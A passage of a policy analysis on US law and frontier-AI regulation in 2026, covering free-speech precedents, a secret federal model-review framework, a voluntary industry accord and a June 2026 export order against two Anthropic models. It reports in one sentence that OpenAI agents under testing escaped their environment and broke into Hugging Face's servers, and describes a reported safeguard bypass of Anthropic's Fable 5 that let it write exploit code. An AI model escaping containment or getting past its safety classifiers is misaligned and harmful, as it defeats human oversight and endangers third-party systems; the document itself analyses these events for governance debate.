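*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the government's best precedent for restricting dangerous advice. The Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny but still let Congress ban Americans from giving expert training to listed terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as using international law. That ruling covered help that people knowingly gave to particular groups, whereas an AI model answers users its developer doesn't know.

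### Expression or dangerous function?

Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, hold that developing, deploying and using AI all involve protected expression. Their strongest argument is that an official who can withdraw a model as dangerous can do so because the official considers it "too woke" or a source of misinformation, and may never have to publish the real reason. Cato notes that the Federal Trade Commission already intends to pursue AI companies for ideological bias in their models that it considers deceptive.

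The opposing view is that a rule on a model's dangerous functions regulates conduct rather than speech. A law against breaking into hospital computers is not a speech law just because the software used to break in can also write poetry. If every rule on a general-purpose technology were a speech rule, adding capabilities to a product would weaken the government's power to regulate its most dangerous use.

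Each argument is correct about some rules. A statute that covers only models able to carry out a serious cyberattack applies regardless of their politics, while a power to block "unsafe" models is open to the abuse Cato describes. Cato mainly objects that no statute limits the government to the riskier uses, and legislators could write one that does.

### What can the state make a company say?

Disclosure rules compel speech rather than restrict it, and American courts have become less tolerant of compelled speech. The test that is easiest for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised that losing clients would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require such disclosures in commercial speech if they are factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to its interest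 and not unduly burdensome.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* when California made anti-abortion pregnancy centres post notices about state services that included abortion. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that judges have since treated scientific disputes as controversial too, such as whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked a California law that made social networks report on how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that the state could still require companies to publish their existing moderation policies.

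On November 9, 2026, the same court decided a climate reporting case that matters for AI regulation. It held that California may require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because those are facts about the business. But the state probably may not require companies to estimate emissions by suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on how climate change could affect their finances. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk-report requirement faced strict scrutiny, and failed, because it called for predictions and value judgements on a contested subject. One of the three judges dissented in part and would also have blocked the rule on companies' own emissions, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. The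 ruling is preliminary, and the losing side can still seek further review.

The leading AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, but applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win later, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

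The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and seemed sceptical of the company's challenge (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). By November 28 the court had not published a decision, and California's disclosure law remained in force (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Campaigners quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad win for xAI would also endanger the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, though they think such a win is unlikely. The climate ruling may be a larger threat to those laws, because it has already been issued and treats a company's forecasts of risk differently from the facts it discloses.

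### State limits on AI images

States have had mixed results defending laws on what people may make with AI, and courts have been hardest on election laws. In early 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on deceptive AI-generated election content because it restricted political speech and exempted broadcasters, according to The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law*. In September a judge in Montana found that the state's election deepfake law probably discriminated by viewpoint, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, but the ruling protected only the groups that had sued.

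Minnesota's election deepfake ban remains in force for now because the legislator who challenged it waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and neighbouring states, held the delay against her, a reason unrelated to free speech.

Minnesota also bans tools that turn a real person's photograph into a fake nude. xAI sued days before the law took effect. In September a district judge refused to suspend the law, without deciding the speech question, but on October 2 the Eighth Circuit suspended it during the appeal in a one-sentence order, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The order gave no reasons and did not address whether a fake nude is protected speech. xAI did not dispute that the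 state has an interest in curbing such images, according to the ruling quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

xAI's case against Colorado has not produced a ruling on speech either. The company challenged a law on AI discrimination in April 2026, partly as compelled speech, and the Justice Department joined in. The parties agreed to pause the case, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* explains. In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

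### Stopping publication in advance

American courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Some justices stressed that Congress had never given the president that power.

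The government did better in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication, partly because the article contained technical information rather than history, and partly because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed such orders. The judge reasoned that wrongly delaying an article would do less harm than wrongly allowing one that could contribute to nuclear war. About six months later a newspaper printed much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

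### Three invented rules in court

Suppose Congress orders every covered developer to publish a safety framework. Requiring the company to describe the tests it runs, the results that would trigger extra safeguards and who can halt a release resembles the emissions disclosure that the Ninth Circuit allowed. Requiring it to also publish its own estimate of catastrophic risk resembles the climate-risk reports.

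The government would have a better case than California had on climate, since preventing mass death is a stronger interest than informing investors. But the court suggested that California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly instead. Applied to AI, this reasoning could push a legislature that wants a mild rule towards a harsher one. The California legislature's finding that AI developers' voluntary disclosures were incomplete is valuable because it helps answer the court's suggestion about voluntary disclosure. Sending the risk estimate only to officials might not help, because the Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California requirement to report risks to children, even though the state would have kept those reports confidential.

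A law could require developers to submit a model to the government for testing before release. If officials can only test and comment, and the developer may release the model after a fixed deadline, the law mostly regulates access to a product. xAI or Cato could still object that the wait delays speech, but a short wait that applies regardless of the views in a model's output should survive intermediate scrutiny. Safety limits on content are harder to defend, and a test for political bias would be much harder.

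A regulator that can withhold approval for a model may face stricter free-speech limits. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board with the power to block films before cinemas showed them had to go to court quickly, prove its case and get a prompt decision. A court that regards releasing a model as speech could demand the same of an AI regulator. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue before it can block a model would fit *Freedman* well, but ARI's rule that a company must pause until a dispute is resolved would not.

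The last rule forbids anyone to release the weights of a model above a given level of capability. It is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because it stops publication altogether and a court may see it as a prior restraint. A framework limited to facts is the safest of the three rules, since an appeals court has just allowed something similar. Testing without the power to block a release is probably almost as safe, but no court has ruled on it.

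The choice of threshold also affects the ban's chances in court. A limit based on biological advice depends on what a model can tell people, so it looks like a rule on content and is more likely to face strict scrutiny. A limit based on training compute avoids that problem but would cover many harmless models, so a court could find it too broad.

### Why open weights are the hardest case

Under free-speech law, courts usually accept punishment after publication more readily than a ban beforehand, because later punishment still lets a speaker publish and defend the decision in court. This approach works badly for model weights. Once thousands of people have copied a model, a fine cannot undo the release, and anyone with a copy can train away its safeguards. A developer who was wrongly made to wait can still publish later. This difference is the government's strongest argument for restricting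 release in advance, and the judge in the *Progressive* case accepted a similar argument.

If officials could also make this argument without evidence, it would justify blocking any publication, since every publication is irreversible and governments have predicted disaster from many that proved harmless. Stewart's test requires the government to show that the harm would be direct and immediate as well as irreparable. That is hard to show when a stranger would have to download the model, remove its safeguards and carry out an attack months later. And if a foreign developer already offers an equally capable model for download, a ban prevents very little, just as restraining one publication did little once another newspaper had described the bomb.

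Openly released models have benefits that a company's hosted service cannot fully replace. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) points out that anyone can inspect and modify these models and run them on their own equipment, so no company can read the user's questions or withdraw the model. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the Commerce Department that the department might have to tailor any limits on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

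Rozenshtein is probably right that weights are mainly functional, and a court that agrees may apply intermediate scrutiny or even treat a ban as a rule on conduct, but Congress should not count on that. A ban would be most likely to survive in court if Congress wrote it into a statute, limited it to a few measured abilities, and made the government prove to a judge, within days, that the particular model has one of them and that nothing comparable is already public. It should not cover research papers or source code, since a ban on those would be much closer to the one Bernstein fought. Even then the government could lose, because a judge applying the Pentagon Papers standard would require near-certainty of harm, which safety tests can rarely establish.

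## What happens when government review is voluntary and secret?

Since June 2026 the federal government has been examining frontier models before release without a statute, a published standard or judicial oversight. President Trump signed the order behind these reviews, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

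The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The text allows the government up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", so the public may wait considerably longer. News reports usually describe this as 30 days of access before public release.

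Section 3(c) states that the scheme does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for AI models. But that statement covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against two Anthropic models.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Some industry officials wanted that cut to 14, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. Trump called off the draft's signing in May, saying he didn't want to hinder America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the draft, which was also voluntary and had the same clause against licensing.

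### A seven-page secret

The agencies finished the framework on time, in a seven-page document dated July 31. A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) implied that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On August 4 officials showed it to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so even the companies in the scheme rely partly on memory.

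Outsiders know the framework's contents only from people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source (its developer keeps the parameters private), has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source in Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) said the definition amounts to telling companies they will know when they are making a new frontier model.

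During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, logs record who uses it, and the developer's staff have only limited access. These restrictions on internal use are stricter than those in most proposals. But officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, and by then a company may have been using a model internally for months. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent that, and the framework has no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

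The framework leaves out open-weight models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that this omits the Chinese models Washington worries about most. Smaller and open-source laboratories fear that customers will prefer closed models because those look government-approved.

On September 9, ARI (2026) and 27 other groups, including the progressive Center for American Progress and the free-market R Street Institute, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold parts of it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act. The lawsuit first produced 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

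On October 30 the government refused to release any part of 30 further records, including the framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). No later release is known. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

Of the 30 records, 28 are messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access. The government says the names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that the surest way to become a trusted partner is to already be a customer of a large laboratory.

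### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a review of this kind before the framework was finished. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that in late June OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit its newest models to partners that officials had vetted. The earliest of the 28 messages, dated June 25, fits that account. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the restricted stage lasted two weeks, and that it never became clear when the review period began, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. By early August roughly 100 organisations had early access to frontier models under the government's process, and officials had published no criteria for joining.

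A staged release can make the public safer. If a model finds a serious flaw in hospital software, the supplier needs time to fix it, and hospitals need time to install the fix, before criminals can use the same model. A small hospital outside the scheme still benefits if its supplier is a trusted partner. If the supplier is not, the delay protects neither the hospital nor the people who maintain the free software that the supplier's product depends on.

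Little is publicly known about later reviews. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say who took part. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not name the participants.

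CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could have filled some of this gap. But it has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). (The administration has also renamed it CAISSI, because it now calls AI "super intelligence".)

### The White House Accord

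Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a separate voluntary agreement on September 29. The one-page document is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so "the Accord" and "the Joint Commitment" both refer to it. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the six companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

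The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord, in which each company promised four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that must monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, and must stop it from breaking into other systems. The second is an internal team that checks that those controls work, the third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives both sets of findings. The companies also agreed that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

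Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates added at a December 3 meeting. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The companies are thus due to hire auditors a month before the standards are due.

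The Accord covers how companies supervise themselves and gives the government no access to models, so it does not replace the June framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thought the White House had gone "in the other direction" from June. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court as a contract with the public.

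Voluntary, secret review could still do some good. If the companies keep their promises, outside auditors will be at work a year before Illinois begins requiring audits in 2028. But the Accord does not require a company to publish what its auditor finds, and a company that breaks its promise faces no stated penalty.

### The case for doing it this way

Supporters can argue first that this kind of review is quick to set up and change. The agencies had a procedure two months after Trump's order, while the *FRONTIER Act* will probably expire with this Congress. Officials can also change a classified threshold as soon as a new model makes it obsolete. The White House cut the review period in the draft order from 90 days to 30, and could change it again without a vote in Congress.

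Some secrecy is necessary. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, and a description of the attacks the NSA uses would help foreign hackers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who has criticized the order's lack of transparency, told Engadget there was "a lot of sense" in letting infrastructure providers find and fix flaws before a model's abilities become widely available.

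The order creates no licensing power, which is its most attractive feature for civil liberties. A developer that refuses a review breaks no law, and the next president can abolish the scheme in a day. But the scheme also offers weaker protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger.

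Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The NSA's director decides which models meet a standard that the agency helped to write, and no outside expert checks the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, and their staff can work with classified material. Using such assessors would be an improvement even if the government published nothing more.

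### Can a company say no?

Whether the review is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Suppose a 30-day delay would cost a developer $150 million, and an order to withdraw the model would cost it $3 billion. The developer would accept the delay if it thought refusing carried more than a 5% chance of such an order, because 5% of $3 billion is $150 million. No official would have to threaten it, and after the June order against Anthropic, no developer could reasonably put that chance at zero.

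De Mooy thinks the laboratories probably made a calculation like this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by Nolan, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime".

Compliance alone does not prove coercion, though. A developer may take part because it wants the NSA's help finding dangers it has missed, or wants to tell customers that its model passed a government review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, so the largest companies had some influence over it. The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a developer that declined and suffered no consequences, but because participation is secret, the public could not recognise such a case.

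### Jawboning

American lawyers call it jawboning when officials informally press a private party to do something the officials have not lawfully ordered. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers later visited to ask what action they had taken. The commission had no power to ban a book, and the state argued that distributors were free to ignore it. The Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly disregard veiled threats from officials. It also objected that the distributors had received no notice or hearing.

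In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun-rights groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into suppressing someone else's speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's wording, tone and power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

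In the case of GPT-5.6, two of these factors favour a finding of coercion. The Commerce Department had just shown its power over AI developers, and OpenAI could easily have seen a request from the same government as a threat. But nobody outside the talks knows how officials worded the request or whether they mentioned consequences.

A First Amendment claim would also require a court to treat the release of a model as speech, or to find that the restriction burdened users' right to receive it. Both precedents involved officials who disliked what somebody was saying, whereas screening a model for hacking ability has a purpose unrelated to opinion. A challenge to an ordinary security review would therefore probably fail. The claim would be much stronger if officials used the review to make a developer change its model's political answers. Jain fears this use of security as a pretext, and an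 unpublished process would make it hard to detect.

The people best placed to detect government coercion have little reason or ability to sue. A developer would have to accuse the government that will review its next model. A researcher who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would face the same problem as the social-media users in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), whom the Supreme Court turned away because they could not show that officials, rather than the platforms, had caused the restrictions on their posts. OpenAI could plausibly say that it chose the staged release itself, and the researcher cannot see its agreement with the government.

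### Public thresholds, secret tests

De Mooy accepts that the government should review dangerous models and keep its test methods classified, but wants it to publish the thresholds. Export control has worked this way for decades. The rules stated the encryption key length or computer speed that required a licence, and the government kept its assessment methods secret.

The comparison is imperfect because an engineer chooses a key's length and knows it exactly, while a developer can measure a model's hacking ability only roughly, and only after training. Suppose the government announced that it would review any model able to complete at least half of a set of network attacks that take an expert 20 hours, but kept the test networks secret. A developer could build similar networks and try 40 attacks. If 12 succeeded, the success rate would be 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points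 either way, so the model would very probably be below the 50% threshold. If 18 succeeded, the range would be about 30% to 60%, which includes the threshold, so the developer would have to ask the government whether the model qualified for review.

A public threshold would therefore settle the clear cases and leave the close ones to officials, which is much better than making every developer ask. The government could improve developers' estimates by publishing old test networks after replacing them. De Mooy would add a public screen based on training compute, but warns that compute does not define risk. Officials would also have to keep the numbers up to date. In 1999 a new Apple desktop computer was fast enough to fall under American export limits on powerful machines, and the government soon had to raise the limits.

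Only the first of De Mooy's five questions is about thresholds. The other four are about time limits, access, appeals and public reporting, and the government could answer most of them without revealing anything about how the NSA tests a model.

| Question | What outsiders know now | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | It is closed-source, advanced and a security risk, with no clear definitions | The types and levels of ability that trigger a review |
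| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | When the period starts, the longest extension, and what happens at the end |
| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations by August, most of them unnamed | The criteria for becoming a partner |
| Can a developer appeal? | The executive order creates no enforceable rights | How to obtain written reasons and a second decision |
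| What will the public learn? | Nobody has a duty to report results | Yearly numbers of reviews, their length and their outcomes |

De Mooy wants a developer to be free to release its model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. OpenAI's plan has a similar default. This default is safe only if the government has an adequate emergency power to use when it finds a serious danger on the last day.

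The names of the trusted partners are harder to publish than the other items, because a full list would show attackers which banks and utilities lacked early access. The criteria for choosing them can be published without that risk. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, write criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a small water company could apply without first becoming a large AI laboratory's customer.

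## What did the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models show?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, before midnight. The US government had never explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, and no statute set out how to do it, so officials improvised with export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep foreigners from getting sensitive goods and know-how.

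### From release to recall

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on June 9, with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests. It offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, mainly to a few members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

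The events that led to the order began at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's.

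The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Quartz (2026) reported that President Trump had personally authorised the action.

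Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled.

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

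### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department usually sets these requirements in published regulations, but its Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but it had never sent one that covered all foreigners.

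The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". Giving controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco therefore needs the same licence as a customer in Mumbai, although a permanent resident doesn't.

Lutnick cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the department had apparently never used it before. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide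 a factual basis for concern about that risk, but knows of no precedent for using the risk to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

The larger difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 never receive the model's parameters. They send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export law. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

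Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the department might have been trying to control.

| What officials might control | Fit with export law | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, since the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees at Anthropic, but no ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer is information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool | Foreign users who could get such answers past the safeguards |
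| Any use of the model | Poor, given the bureau's own past advice | Every foreign user |

Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was at least plausible, but he wrote before the letter's text became public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also face a First Amendment challenge. The letter's text supports Bullock's view, because Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, however they planned to use the model. But judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, so the government could still have won.

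### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, became the order's main public defender. The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* (2026) quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the bypass, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". Sacks found it hard to understand how a company that had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon could call a bypass of its safeguards minor. Other officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

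Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, described a demonstration that had found a few minor flaws, all previously known. Other public models could find those flaws without any bypass. The statement did not mention that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) revealed this four days later. Security teams often write such code to understand and repair a flaw, but the omission made the bypass look milder than it was.

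Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in tests, many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit.

This is good evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself. Other tools could have found the same flaws, but the bypass might also unlock more dangerous abilities. Testing for that would mean trying it on flaws that only a model of Mythos's ability can find. Anthropic concluded that the bypass exposed no such ability, but the tests it describes were all on the flaws in Amazon's report.

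Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request. According to Fortune (2026), she found the bypass easy to use but judged that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Anthropic chose her, so she was not fully independent, but she is the only named outside expert known to have read the report and described it in detail.

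Anthropic says that testers at the Commerce Department's CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published that finding itself. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had just treated as inadequate. Both judgements could be right, since strong safeguards can still have a gap.

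Anthropic has since proposed scoring a bypass on four criteria, in a scheme it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily someone else could find it. On the evidence so far, Amazon's bypass would score low on added capability and probably high on ease of use, because it was so simple. Officials struck by how easy it was and Anthropic staff struck by how little it added may therefore both have read the report correctly. Added capability ought to count most, though, because an easy route to something already available elsewhere adds very little danger.

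### What the shutdown cost

Customers had Fable 5 for three days and then lost it for more than two weeks. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers and has staff in Canada, had built its platform around the model. It sued the government on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. A company suing for relief has an incentive to stress its losses, but a small firm that relies on one model is also vulnerable to an outage.

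The order also took Mythos 5 from people who were using it to find and repair flaws before criminals could exploit them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the order. Losing the model set back the cyber capabilities of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Attackers could still use every other tool they had. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security firm ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model that week to carry out a complete ransomware attack on a machine in a demonstration.

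As written, the order restricted only foreigners. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost the right to use Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for 18 days, whether they came from Canada or China. Rozenshtein points out that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's partners abroad waited longest. On June 30, after the controls had been lifted, the company was still coordinating with the government to restore their access to Mythos 5.

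American customers lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else. If it had checked its users' identities, only foreigners would have lost access. The shutdown would then have disrupted fewer customers, but it would have been more discriminatory. There would also have been much less pressure to end it, since American companies and security experts would have had less reason to complain.

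Anthropic's new classifier, still in use after the order ended, stops the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company gives no figure for the increase. At launch it said that its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users usually get a weaker answer rather than no answer.

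Measured losses from the order are hard to find. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists the order among the government actions that could hurt its business, but the article gives no amount. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, modelled the order's effect on Anthropic's value after 90 days. Its pessimistic forecast rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion when the ban was lifted, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. There is no measure of the order's benefit either. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to a harmful result, but an attack that the shutdown prevented would leave no trace.

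### Was the order fair?

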